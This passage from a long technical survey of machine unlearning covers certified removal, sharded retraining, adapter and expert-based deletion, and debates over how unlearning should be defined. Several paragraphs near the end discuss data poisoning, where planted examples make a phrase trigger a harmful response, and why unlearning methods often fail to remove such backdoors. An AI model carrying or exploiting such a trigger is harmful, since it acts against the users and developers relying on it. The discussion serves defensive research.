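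A single Newton step can also remove several records at once. This is faster but less precise, because the step uses curvature measured only at the starting point. The limit on the remaining gradient then grows with the square of the number of records. In the running example, ten deletions made one after another leave a gradient of at most 0.1, while ten made together can leave about 1.

These worst-case figures are very pessimistic. Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on the leftover gradient that the developer computes from the actual data and step. On a dataset of handwritten digits, this limit was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case one, so the same noise allows several orders of magnitude more deletions. The true leftover gradient was much smaller still.

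### Speed and accuracy in practice

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used a million photographs from LSUN, which covers ten kinds of scene. The other two datasets were SST, which contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

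On LSUN and SST, a neural network turned each input into a list of features, and only the linear model on top learned from the data that people might ask to delete. The network for LSUN had learned from a billion Instagram images, and the one for SST was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. On SVHN, the feature network was trained with differential privacy on the same data as the linear model.

| Dataset | Input to the linear model | Time to remove | Time to retrain | Approximate speed-up |
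|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s | 390 times |
| LSUN | Features from a fixed image network | 0.48 s | 124 s | 260 times |
| SST | Features from RoBERTa | 0.07 s | 61.5 s | 870 times |
| SVHN | Features from a differentially private network | 0.27 s | 1.5 h | 20,000 times |

At 0.48 seconds each, 10,000 deletions from the LSUN model would take 80 minutes, whereas retraining after each one would take two weeks in total. The model could support more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 before it needed retraining, but the noise this required lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Guo and colleagues call this a small drop, although the error rate rose by almost half. A developer who expects fewer deletions can use less noise and lose less accuracy.

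Some examples were much harder to remove than others. On MNIST, oddly shaped 3s and 8s required the largest corrections and typical ones the smallest, presumably because the model depends more on an example when nothing else in the data resembles it.

The guarantee for LSUN and SST covers only the linear model. If RoBERTa had also been trained on a review, deleting the review from the linear model would leave its influence on RoBERTa in place. Guo and colleagues assume that the feature network was trained only on public data that nobody will ask to remove.

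The SVHN experiment does not rely on this assumption. If the feature network is differentially private, its ε and the linear model's ε add up to the ε for the whole system. With a total ε of about 0.1 and support for ten deletions, the combined system reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. The gain came from treating the convex part separately, while the non-convex part still relied on differential privacy alone.

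### How many deletions a model can absorb

Deleting data can make a model less accurate even when the deletion is perfect. Sekhari and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the average of zeros and ones that are equally common in the population. Suppose it has 1,000 examples, 500 of each, and 200 people with a 1 ask for deletion. Exact retraining gives an average of 300/800 = 0.375, although the population average is still 0.5. The expected squared error on new data rises by 0.125², or about 0.016, which is more than the 0.01 allowed by their measure, deletion capacity. In this example the limit is 166 deletions, however good the method. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some strongly convex losses every method has such a limit, a fixed fraction of the dataset below 100%, even if it can use all the retained data.

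Below this limit, the noise determines the capacity. Sekhari and colleagues use nearly the same Newton step as Guo and colleagues but add the noise to the weights afterwards. They store the Hessian as their summary, which has 100 million entries for a model with 10,000 parameters, regardless of the number of examples.

Their figure of n/d^(1/4) deletions, for n examples and d parameters, comes from the amount of noise needed to hide the difference between the updated weights and the retrained ones. After m deletions, the Newton step ends within a distance proportional to m²/n² of the retrained weights. Noise of that size in each of d coordinates has a total length of about √d · m²/n². Accuracy holds as long as this length stays below some constant, which gives m proportional to n/d^(1/4). With differential privacy alone, the noise has to hide the full effect of the m records, a distance proportional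 to m/n. Keeping √d · m/n below a constant allows only about n/√d deletions. Knowing which records to delete helps because the Newton step removes most of their effect before noise is added.

Huang and Canonne found the exact rate for methods that keep nothing except the model. If α is the permitted increase in loss, the capacity for convex losses is of the order of

n · ε · α / √(d ln(1/δ))

For strongly convex losses, √α replaces α. At α = 0.01, the difference is tenfold, ignoring constants, so strong convexity helps here too.

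These methods need a loss with smooth second derivatives, which excludes some popular regularisers. One is the ℓ1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, but has a kink at zero. In *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022), Suriyakumar and Wilson extended certified deletion to such penalties and to requests that arrive one at a time, with a deletion capacity in line with the earlier results. Their method needs slightly stronger assumptions about the curvature of the loss.

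### Gradient descent from the old model

The compute needed to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *Descent-to-Delete* avoids the inversion by running ordinary gradient descent on the retain set, starting from the current model. It then adds Gaussian noise to the version the developer publishes.

The proof needs two consequences of strong convexity. Deleting one of n records moves the minimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, and each gradient step reduces the distance to the minimum by at least a fixed percentage. Suppose a deletion moves the minimum by at most s, and the developer then runs enough steps to cut the distance to a tenth of what it was. Starting from the exact minimum, the remaining distance is at most 0.1s after one deletion, 0.1 × (0.1s + s) = 0.11s after the second and 0.111s after the third, and it never exceeds s/9. Each update removes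 most of the error left by earlier ones, so the noise doesn't have to grow with the number of deletions the way it does in Guo and colleagues' method.

The disadvantage is that every gradient step goes through the whole retain set. Retraining to the same accuracy would need about ln(εn/√d) additional passes, ignoring constants. For a million examples, 784 parameters and ε = 1, that is only about ten, so the speedup is probably far smaller than the several-hundredfold speedups Guo and colleagues measured.

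Adding fresh noise at each publication also limits what someone can learn by comparing the models published before and after a deletion. *Descent-to-Delete* shows that the pair is (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. Guo and colleagues' deletion step adds no new randomness, so it offers no such protection. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the developer can add a regulariser to make it so, though the proof then requires her to keep a secret, noise-free model.

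### As many parameters as examples

The guarantees so far are useful mainly when examples far outnumber parameters. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the two numbers are comparable and grow together.

One problem is that the guarantee depends on a strong regulariser. In the worked example, the regulariser's overall strength, λn, was 10,000. Guo and colleagues' formula assumes that this strength grows with the dataset, but Zou and colleagues keep it fixed. If it were 1 for a million examples, λ would be 0.000001, and the limit on the leftover gradient would rise from 0.01 to a million. The theorem would still be true but would no longer guarantee anything useful. Zou and colleagues show that Sekhari and colleagues' limits also grow without bound when the strength is fixed.

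They get useful bounds by allowing the certificate to fail on a small, unlikely set of datasets, whereas Guo and colleagues' certificate covers every dataset. Up to logarithmic factors, one Newton step then comes within about 1/√n of the retrained weights, and two steps come within about 1/n. Two steps did even better in their simulations.

Whether that is close enough depends on the noise. Zou and colleagues use a multidimensional form of Laplace noise, whose typical length grows in proportion to the number of parameters p. The resulting prediction error is about √p times the distance the noise has to hide. When p is close to n, the error after one step is about √n × 1/√n, which does not shrink as the amount of data grows. A second step reduces it to about √n × 1/n = 1/√n, which shrinks with more data. They conclude that one step is not enough even to delete a single record.

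Pandey and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, needed only one step of the same accuracy because they used Gaussian noise and the definition that suits it. The typical length of Gaussian noise grows only with √p. At 10,000 parameters, it is about 100 times shorter than Laplace noise that hides the same distance, although ε does not mean quite the same thing in the two definitions. They simulated logistic regression with 500 to 5,000 parameters and an equal number of examples, applying one Newton step with each kind of noise. As the models grew, the error stayed flat with Laplace noise but fell by a factor of about three with Gaussian noise.

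These papers can certify only a small number of deletions. With n training examples, Pandey and colleagues' proof requires the number to stay well below n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million examples. Zou and colleagues' proof requires it to stay below n^(1/3), or 100 for a million examples, and needs extra Newton steps near that limit. Sekhari and colleagues' formula would give about 32,000 for a million examples and a million parameters, but its assumptions do not hold in that setting. The limits from Pandey and Zou may be lower than necessary, since the error in both sets of simulations grew more slowly with the number of deletions than the proofs allow for. Both of these papers still assume a convex loss and a strongly convex regulariser.

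### The cost of removing unusual data

A plain Newton step is reliable only if the retrained model is near the original one, and it may not be when the forget set is large or unusual. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, Doikov and Koloskova (2026) prove that their method converges fast from any distance for linear models with logistic, exponential or squared loss. The method increases the curvature in the Newton formula in proportion to the current gradient, which shortens the steps while the model is far from its target. They also add less noise in directions where the retained data determine the weights precisely.

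Increasing the precision a thousandfold adds about ln(1,000) ≈ 7 Newton steps, ignoring constants. Gradient descent with a strongly convex regulariser needs those 7 additional steps multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the data and shrinks with stronger regularisation. A Newton step takes more computation than a gradient step, so the difference in running time is smaller than the step counts suggest.

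The number of Newton steps depends mainly on how large a share of the data the developer removes and how badly the model predicts it. Well-predicted records take fewer steps to delete because the retained data already contain most of the information they contributed. Badly predicted records take more, which agrees with what Guo and colleagues saw with misshapen digits. Even for a linear model, deletion therefore takes the most computation for people whose data are least like everyone else's. None of these proofs covers the training of a whole neural network, because its loss is not convex.

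## The case for exact unlearning by partial retraining

Retraining works even when the loss is not convex, so some researchers want developers to reduce the work it takes by organising the original training so that each example affects only a small part of the computation. To delete an example, developers then repeat only that part. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in another paper called *Machine Unlearning*, prefer this to guarantees based on noise because any ε above zero allows a deleted example some remaining influence, and because they want a guarantee that non-experts can understand. But developers have to choose this kind of training before they know what anyone will ask them to delete.

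### Two ways to make clustering forget

Ginart and colleagues tried the idea on k-means clustering, which divides data points into k groups. The standard algorithm picks k starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Deleting a point shifts one centre slightly. That may move other points into different groups, which shifts more centres, so the effect spreads through later rounds much as it does in neural network training.

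Their first algorithm, quantized k-means, stops this spread by rounding the centres to a grid in every round. Suppose a group has 1,000 points with an average of 5.2, and the grid has a point every 0.5. The centre rounds to 5. Deleting a point at 9 changes the average to about 5.196, which still rounds to 5, so the next round starts from the same centre. The deletion procedure checks every stored round in this way. It retrains from scratch if any rounded centre would have changed, or if the deleted point was one of the starting centres. Otherwise it keeps the existing clusters, which are the ones that retraining would give. A coarser grid makes retraining rarer but the clusters less accurate.

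The second algorithm, divide-and-conquer k-means, assigns the points at random to small batches, clusters each batch separately, and then clusters the resulting centres. A deletion affects only one batch and the final step. With 100,000 points, 300 batches and five clusters per batch, a deletion requires re-clustering about 333 points and then 1,500 centres.

Ginart and colleagues tested two algorithms by deleting 1,000 points one at a time from each of six datasets and comparing the running time with retraining after every deletion. The average speed-up was more than 100 times, with quantized k-means averaging about 226 and divide-and-conquer about 30. Quantized k-means also varied far more, from 584 times on a dataset with a million records to 2.2 times on the MNIST digits. Each MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, so each centre has 784 coordinates, and a change in the rounding of any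 one of them forces a full retraining. The clustering loss rose by less than 4% in eight of the twelve tests, but by 44% in the worst case.

Ginart and colleagues suggested that rounding the training steps of a neural network might work too. The MNIST result is discouraging for models with billions of parameters. Dividing up the data has worked better.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues applied the same principle to neural networks in a method they call SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated".

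1. The developer splits the training set at random into disjoint parts, called shards.
2. She trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information during training.
3. She divides each shard into slices. The shard's model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, then on the first three, and so on. Before adding each slice she saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at that moment.
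4. To classify a new input, all the models vote, or she averages their probabilities.
5. When a deletion request comes, she finds the shard and slice that contain the example, loads the last checkpoint from before that slice, and retrains this one model from there without the example.

The result is exact unlearning, but the procedure A in the definition is sharded training. The output matches a retrained collection of small models, which can be much less accurate than one model trained on the whole retain set.

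With 20 shards, a single deletion requires retraining on a twentieth of the data. Slices speed up retraining by a further factor of at most 1.5 on average, because every deletion repeats the last training stages, which use the most slices and take the longest.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each, handling several deletions together as a batch:

| Dataset | Deletions in the batch | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
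|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Less than 2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Less than 2 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per class, so each shard had only about 64 per class to learn from. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about four percentage points of accuracy.

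Starting all the models from the same pretrained network brought a larger improvement. Bourtoule and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and used sharded training only to adapt it to CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection. With ten shards, accuracy fell by less than one point on the same five-guess measure, and by about four points when only the first guess counted. The guarantee then covers only the CIFAR-100 data, not the ImageNet data used for pretraining.

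### Scattered deletions

The speed-ups in the table fall mainly because the batches get larger. With 20 shards, a given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 19/20, and it escapes 20 of them with probability (19/20)²⁰, or about 0.36. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

20 × (1 − (19/20)²⁰) ≈ 12.8

Twenty deletions are a negligible share of a large dataset, yet they force the developer to retrain almost two thirds of the system, so the speed-up from sharding is only about 1.6. The same formula gives speed-ups of 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 for the batches of 8, 18 and 39 in the table, and slicing accounts for most of the remaining speed-up reported there. At 60 deletions, 19 shards need retraining on average, and sharding has hardly any advantage.

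Bourtoule and colleagues expect requests to be rare, about one per million training examples, based on figures from Google about the right to be forgotten. But the saving depends on the number of requests per shard, which grows with the dataset. At that rate, a collection of a billion documents would receive 1,000 requests. Handling them together would almost certainly require retraining all 20 shards. Handling them one at a time would require the equivalent of 50 full retrainings, since each request takes a twentieth of one.

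A developer can reduce retraining by putting the data of people she expects to request deletion in the same few shards, or at least by keeping all of one person's posts together. A request to delete 100 posts then affects one shard instead of nearly all of them. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that such grouping could make a model less fair, since the people it works badly for may be the most likely to withdraw their data.

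### Why language-model pretraining is a bad fit

*Unlearning in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, calls methods like SISA "rarely practical" for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and much more storage. Using 20 shards with 50 slices each produces 1,000 checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, these take up 14 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, and far more for the largest models.

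Storage is probably the smaller problem. A language model trained on a twentieth of the text is weaker than one trained on all of it, and combining 20 weak models recovers only part of the difference. All 20 also have to run for every token. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that adding shards reduces the computation needed for deletion but increases the computation needed for both training and use, and makes the combined model worse.

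Training text also contains duplicates. The calculations for sharding assume that each example is in one shard, but the same news report or forum post can appear on many websites. If 20 copies of a passage are scattered randomly over 20 shards, deleting them all affects about 13 shards on average, the same as deleting 20 unrelated examples. A developer could put identical copies in the same shard beforehand, but quotations and lightly edited versions are harder to find.

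Retraining must also start from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the first deleted example, so removing one document from early in pretraining means repeating almost the entire run.

### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tests how precisely a repeated training run can reproduce the original. During training, the system logs which examples went into each small batch, the random seed, the learning rate (which sets the size of the steps) and when each parameter update happened. To delete examples, it loads a checkpoint from before they first appeared and replays the log. It replaces each deleted example with a dummy text that has zero weight, so the replay doesn't need the deleted text.

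He tried this on three open models with about 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. In every test, the replayed model was bit-for-bit identical to the model from a separate run in which the deleted examples also had zero weight. The internal state of the optimizer, the program that computes the updates, matched too. This shows that the computation is repeatable, but because the two runs shared most of their code, the comparison could not reveal an error common to both.

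His reference is the original run with gaps where the removed examples were. Ordinary retraining would regroup the remaining examples into full batches, which led to different parameters on the smallest model. The replay is therefore exact for a narrower target than the retrained model in the usual definition.

The replay saved almost no time. When Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the examples from the 2.8-billion-parameter run, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run had taken 3,183. If m deleted examples are scattered evenly over a single pass through the data, the first one comes on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the developer has to replay

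m/(m + 1)

of the run. That is half of it for one deletion and 95% for 20. Deletions near the end are cheaper. In one test on the smallest model, where the deleted examples came late, the replay covered 41% of the updates.

The exactness result covers only fine-tuning or continued training that starts from a finished model. Every run used a single graphics processor, with fixed hardware and software, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Pretraining a large model spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of processors, and Abdullah X did not test whether replay remains exact in that setting.

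### Adapters that the developer can switch off

Most other attempts follow the transfer-learning experiment of Bourtoule and colleagues. They start from a pretrained model, treat it as permanent, and keep only the contributions of later data separate. One way is to use adapters, small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while the original ones stay fixed.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) trains adapters in different layers of the network on different slices of the data. It trains the last layer's adapter on slice 1, freezes it, then trains the adapter in the layer before on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone deletes an example in slice 3, the method switches off every adapter that learned from that slice, and the first two adapters trained continue to work without retraining.

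A deletion in slice 1 would disable every adapter, so they also train copies with the slices in other orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. After a deletion in slice 1, the last copy still has working adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion is in slice 2, they switch to 3412, whose adapters for slices 3 and 4 still work. They retrain only when no working copy is left.

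They fine-tuned language models with up to 13 billion parameters this way. On eight standard tests, the models scored within about 3.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning and sometimes better. They measured the time saved in handling deletion requests only on a small image dataset, where 1,000 requests took a twenty-fifth of the time needed to retrain after each one. The exactness covers fine-tuning data and is of a weaker kind. Switching off an adapter removes the deleted example, but it also removes what the adapter learned from other people's examples, so the result differs from a model retrained on the whole retain set.

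### Subtracting one person's model

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, use the sum-and-count trick on whole models. They fine-tune a separate copy of a pretrained model on each person's data, record how each copy's parameters changed, and add up these changes to make one merged model. To delete a person's data, they subtract her changes from the sum. Storing everyone's changes would take too much space when there are hundreds of people, so they recreate hers by repeating her fine-tuning. The repeat must give exactly the same numbers as the first run, which again requires identical software and hardware, and the company must still have her data.

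Merging many models normally produces a poor model. On questions about 200 invented authors, the plain merged model did no better than the pretrained model did before fine-tuning. Existing remedies use everyone's changes to adjust the merged model for each person, so each deletion would require redoing the adjustment for everyone.

Kuo and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random sign, plus or minus, for each parameter before any training. Each person's fine-tuning may move a parameter only in the direction of its sign or leave it unchanged. For each person, they store a list of the parameters that moved, called a mask, and apply the merged change only to those parameters when they serve that person. Because the signs do not depend on anyone's data, one person's mask contains no information about anyone else. With masks, the models gave the correct answers about the invented authors an average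 probability of 99%.

The models had between 700 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest experiment merged 2,500 of them. Deleting 500 people one after another would require about 500 short fine-tuning runs, whereas retraining on everyone who remains after each deletion would require about 125,000. The masks for 500 people take up about 16 times as much space as the model. A new user has no mask and gets the plain merged model, which can perform poorly. The method therefore suits a service that adapts a model to people who supply their own data, but it does not provide exact unlearning of the data used in pretraining.

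### Expert modules

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several alternative versions, called experts, and a small component called a router selects which experts process each token. If each expert learns from a different dataset, a developer can remove a dataset's influence by deleting its expert, provided that no trace of the dataset remains in the router or the shared layers.

Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, build such models from separately fine-tuned models with 115 million to 9 billion parameters. They average the shared layers, so a developer can subtract an expert's contribution from the average. The router is a linear regression computed from stored sums, and they subtract the deleted dataset's share from those too. Deletion needs no further training, but for it to be fully exact, the developer also has to recompute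 the remaining datasets' sums by running their text through the new shared layers, because the stored sums were computed using the old ones. The exactness applies only to removing the fine-tuning of whole experts, not to the model they all started from.

Some stages of training are hard to separate like this. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, required changing many more of the shared layers than other training did. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task when the layers that handle tokens stayed fixed, and 46.4 when they could change. Once shared layers change, they contain something from each expert's data, so removing an expert no longer removes everything learned from its data.

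Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) bring separation closest to pretraining in *FlexOlmo*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. Seven further datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, stood in for different owners' private collections. For each dataset, they trained an expert on 50 billion tokens while keeping all the shared layers frozen. The complete model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token.

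Removing an expert takes no computation. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. Keeping the datasets apart reduced quality moderately. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a model trained jointly on the same data with about twice the computation. With equal computation, the joint model averaged 46.3. Experts that share a strong base evidently lose much less quality than models trained from scratch on one shard.

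The guarantee is clearest when each owner's part of the router is trained only on that owner's data. Shi and colleagues also offer an optional last step that tunes the whole router on public documents chosen for their resemblance to the private ones. The documents chosen to match one owner's dataset then influence the other owners' parts of the router, so deleting that dataset exactly would require repeating the tuning, which used 5 billion tokens. Without the tuning, the full model's average score falls from 52.4 to 51.3.

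Deleting an expert also removes a large amount of data at once. To remove one news article and keep the rest, the owner has to retrain the news expert on up to 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as the base model needed. Exactly deleting a web page from the base model's training data would require retraining the base and then all seven experts, because each expert was trained to work with the old base.

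## The case for and against keeping the definition for language models

Exactly deleting one web page from a large language model's pretraining data can still mean repeating almost all of training. Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Some want to keep the retrained model as the standard and admit that most unlearning methods for language models do not aim to match it. Others think unlearning should be judged by the text a model produces, and retraining guarantees little about that text. Some would still compare distributions but assume an attacker who knows less, and others would define unlearning by an audited procedure instead of by its result.

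### Reserving the word for listed data

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the forget set, which must be precisely listed. They don't insist on a particular measure of closeness, which could be (ε, δ) on the parameters or a distance between the answers to a set of prompts, but the comparison must always be with the retrained model.

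Many papers that claim to make language models unlearn something don't compare the result with a retrained model. Some methods lower the probability of certain texts, often by gradient ascent, which reverses training to raise the loss on the forget set. Others scramble the model's internal activity on a topic, replace one fact with another, or train the model to say that it doesn't know. Still others filter prompts and answers without changing the parameters. Yoon and colleagues think all of this work is useful but should be called something else, such as suppression, editing or refusal.

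Their main reason is that these goals depend on someone's policy. If a model must forget how to make bombs, should it withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry? If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? "Forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his novels or the films based on them. A developer can't answer these questions from the training data. But once the developer has fixed the forget set and the training procedure, the distribution of retrained models is fixed too, regardless of what anyone wants the model to say.

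Using one word for both goals also leads to misleading scores. Suppose retrained models correctly answer 30% of questions about a deleted news article, because other articles covered the same event. A model that refuses every such question scores 0%. If lower scores count as better, this model beats the retrained ones, even though a distinguisher would immediately tell it apart from them.

### Capabilities learned from the deleted data

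Yoon and colleagues put most weight on what they call derived capabilities, which are skills or habits that a model gains from the forget set and that extend beyond its examples. In their main case, a company trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another developer's model, and the company's model gets better at mathematics in general. Later the company has to unlearn that data. It could train the model to refuse every question in the dataset, and a test that used only those questions would show complete success, but the model would keep the general improvement.

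Suppose the model solved 40% of unrelated problems before this training and 70% afterwards, while a model retrained without the unauthorised data solves 45%. Under the definition, an unlearned model should solve about 45%. A model that still solves 70% has kept the benefit of the data, while one that solves only 20% has also lost ability it would have had without that data. Yoon and colleagues accept that unlearning can therefore make a good model worse. In their view, a method that deliberately preserves a skill learned from the forget set is not unlearning.

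A second case is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a few training examples so that, for instance, a certain phrase triggers a harmful response. The developer wants the trigger to stop working and cares much less whether the model can recite those examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which the forget set contained only the poisoned examples, and existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

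This is a convincing argument against testing a model only on questions from the forget set, but it depends on the retrained model even more than the definition does. In the example, the 70% means little without the retrained model's 45%. If the rest of the training data had included plenty of licensed reasoning, the retrained model might have reached 69%, and the unauthorised data would have made almost no difference. Yoon and colleagues agree that tests of derived capabilities are meaningful only in comparison with the reference.

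The argument is therefore easiest to apply to fine-tuning data, since finding out what pretraining data contributed takes another pretraining run.

### Standing in for a model that nobody can afford

Yoon and colleagues answer the objection that retraining a large model is infeasible by arguing that a goal can be distinct even if nobody can reach it. They add that switching to an easier goal under the same name hides what a developer is promising. They would accept a substitute for the retrained model if researchers state what it does and does not approximate. The substitutes they suggest are a model with only its fine-tuning stage retrained, a smaller retrained model, or the last checkpoint from before the forget set entered training. A researcher with no usable substitute should claim only that the model does not disclose the material.

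These substitutes can differ considerably from a model retrained without the forget set. An early checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned after the forget set, so a comparison with it mixes the effects of deleted and retained data. Smaller models memorise less. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on the same text. The largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, could complete about 176,000 training passages word for word, while the smallest, with about 350 million, could complete only 77,000. The reply on feasibility is a good argument about what "unlearning" should mean, but it gives the developer of a very large model no way to check that she has achieved it.

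Others object that the retrained model is the wrong target even when it is available, because it may invent an answer where it lacks the facts, or answer correctly because the facts appear elsewhere in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues consider both outcomes acceptable. Deleting data does not guarantee that a model will answer truthfully or stay silent, and the model may use whatever it learned from data that the developer is allowed to use. Requiring more than that means setting a policy on the model's outputs.

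### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues draw nearly the same line as Yoon and colleagues but are more sceptical about the value of retraining. Removal, in their terms, eliminates the effect of chosen training data on a model's parameters, and suppression keeps certain content out of its outputs. They list five mismatches between what people expect of unlearning and what either of these can do:

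1. Suppression does not replace removal. A filter can block a phone number while the number still influences the parameters.
2. Removal does not guarantee suppression. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like can still generate one whose every occurrence the developer deleted.
3. A model is not the same as its outputs, which also depend on the prompt. If a user supplies a woman's address and other details, a model trained on similar people may correctly infer her state of health, even though the developer deleted all her records.
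4. Outputs are not the same as their uses. A harmless fact about one chemical reaction may be the step that a would-be poisoner was missing.
5. Both removal and suppression have side effects on material that nobody meant to target.

The second mismatch is the most damaging to retraining as a remedy for unwanted outputs, and Bogen and colleagues give an example. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so it can be thought of as a model retrained without any unlicensed, copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. But some of the licensed pictures are personal snapshots from places like Disney World, and the model can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted with the character's name.

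Bogen and colleagues observe that suppression often seems to be what people really want, and suggest that researchers who hope to influence policy might do better to work on that. They do not offer a new definition of unlearning.

### Text that survives its own removal

Experiments in 2025 showed that retrained language models can also reproduce text that their developers removed from the training data. Liu and colleagues trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced exactly the next 25. Then they deleted all the completed 50-token passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

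The main cause was near-duplicates. Many of the surviving passages came from templated web pages, such as family histories that differ only in the surname. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for near-copies of a random sample of these passages and found one for each. When they then removed all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the new models completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter also removed about 31% of the training data.

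The 40% figure probably exaggerates the problem for most deletion requests. Liu and colleagues deleted only passages that the first model could reproduce, and models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar completion test on a billion-parameter model. Software licences and other boilerplate were prominent among the passages that model could complete. A private letter that appears once in the training data is much less likely to have near-copies there.

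Overlapping text can matter for personal data too. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined 177 email addresses that models began to reproduce during fine-tuning, although the data contained no exact duplicates of them. The researchers removed other text in which the same names appeared in typical address formats, then repeated the latest part of the training. After that, the models reproduced only 10 of the addresses. This shows that other people's text can help a model recall an address, but not that such text would be enough without the original.

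A dishonest developer could exploit this definition. Liu and colleagues took passages of about 1,000 characters that the models could not have seen, made up to 2,000 copies of each, and replaced tokens at random. Even when they replaced about half the tokens in every copy, a model with only half a billion parameters could reproduce the original after fine-tuning on the copies. A company could therefore delete a text, keep garbled versions of it, and truthfully report that it had retrained without the text.

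Yoon and colleagues answer that a model may use information from authorised data. This is convincing for a newspaper's independent report of the same event, but less so for copies. If another website has reposted a woman's diary, the repost is no more authorised than the page she listed. She would want it in the forget set, and the definition can handle it once it is there. But somebody has to find the repost first, and the five-token filter shows how much unrelated text a developer may lose with a broad search. Even a perfect search would not settle what the request covers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs includes family pictures, or those where she is in the background.

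Copies also weaken retraining as evidence in court. A company accused of copying a novel might retrain without it, get similar output, and argue that the novel was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because excerpts and derivative works may remain in the data. A change in the output would not prove that the novel was the cause either, since two training runs on identical data can produce different text.

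### Concepts that nobody can list

A developer asked to remove a diary knows what to look for. For a concept such as "Spiderman", Bogen and colleagues argue, any list of data to delete is too short or too long. Deleting every copyrighted picture of the character would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books, the human form and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would ruin the model for many other uses. Choosing what to delete is even harder for dangerous skills, because a model could work out the formula of a toxic molecule from ordinary school chemistry, none of which looks like something to delete.

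Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, try to extend the retraining standard to such cases. They assume that the developer has a forget set F with some examples of an unwanted behaviour, while the training data contains a larger set, F_full, with all of them. The goal is then

U(A(D), D, F) ≈ A(D\F_full)

where "≈" means that the two distributions are indistinguishable in some agreed sense. The procedure receives only F but has to generalise from it, much as learning generalises from a sample. They call this "unlearning" and use "untraining" for the older goal of matching A(D\F). Yoon and colleagues use "unlearning" for exactly what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining", so a reader has to check which retrained model a paper has in mind.

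The two goals can require very different changes. If F is one typical photograph of a cat among thousands, a model retrained without it is almost the same as the original, so untraining should change almost nothing. Matching a model that never saw any cat would require a major change. The difference matters in practice for poisoned data, because a developer may find only some of the planted examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a study in which methods that worked with a complete list of these examples failed catastrophically with a partial one. Retraining without the known examples might not help either, since the remaining ones might be enough to keep the trigger working.

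But F does not determine F_full, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. Ten documents about one nerve agent could be a sample of texts on that agent, on nerve agents or on toxic chemicals, and each reading would give a different retrained model. Choosing among them is the kind of policy decision that Yoon and colleagues wanted to keep out of the definition. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because so many kinds of example contribute to them that no natural F_full exists. Their definition is useful for something like a planted trigger, which has a definite set of examples. But if a model can piece a skill together from harmless textbooks, F_full would have to include those textbooks.

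### What suppression leaves behind

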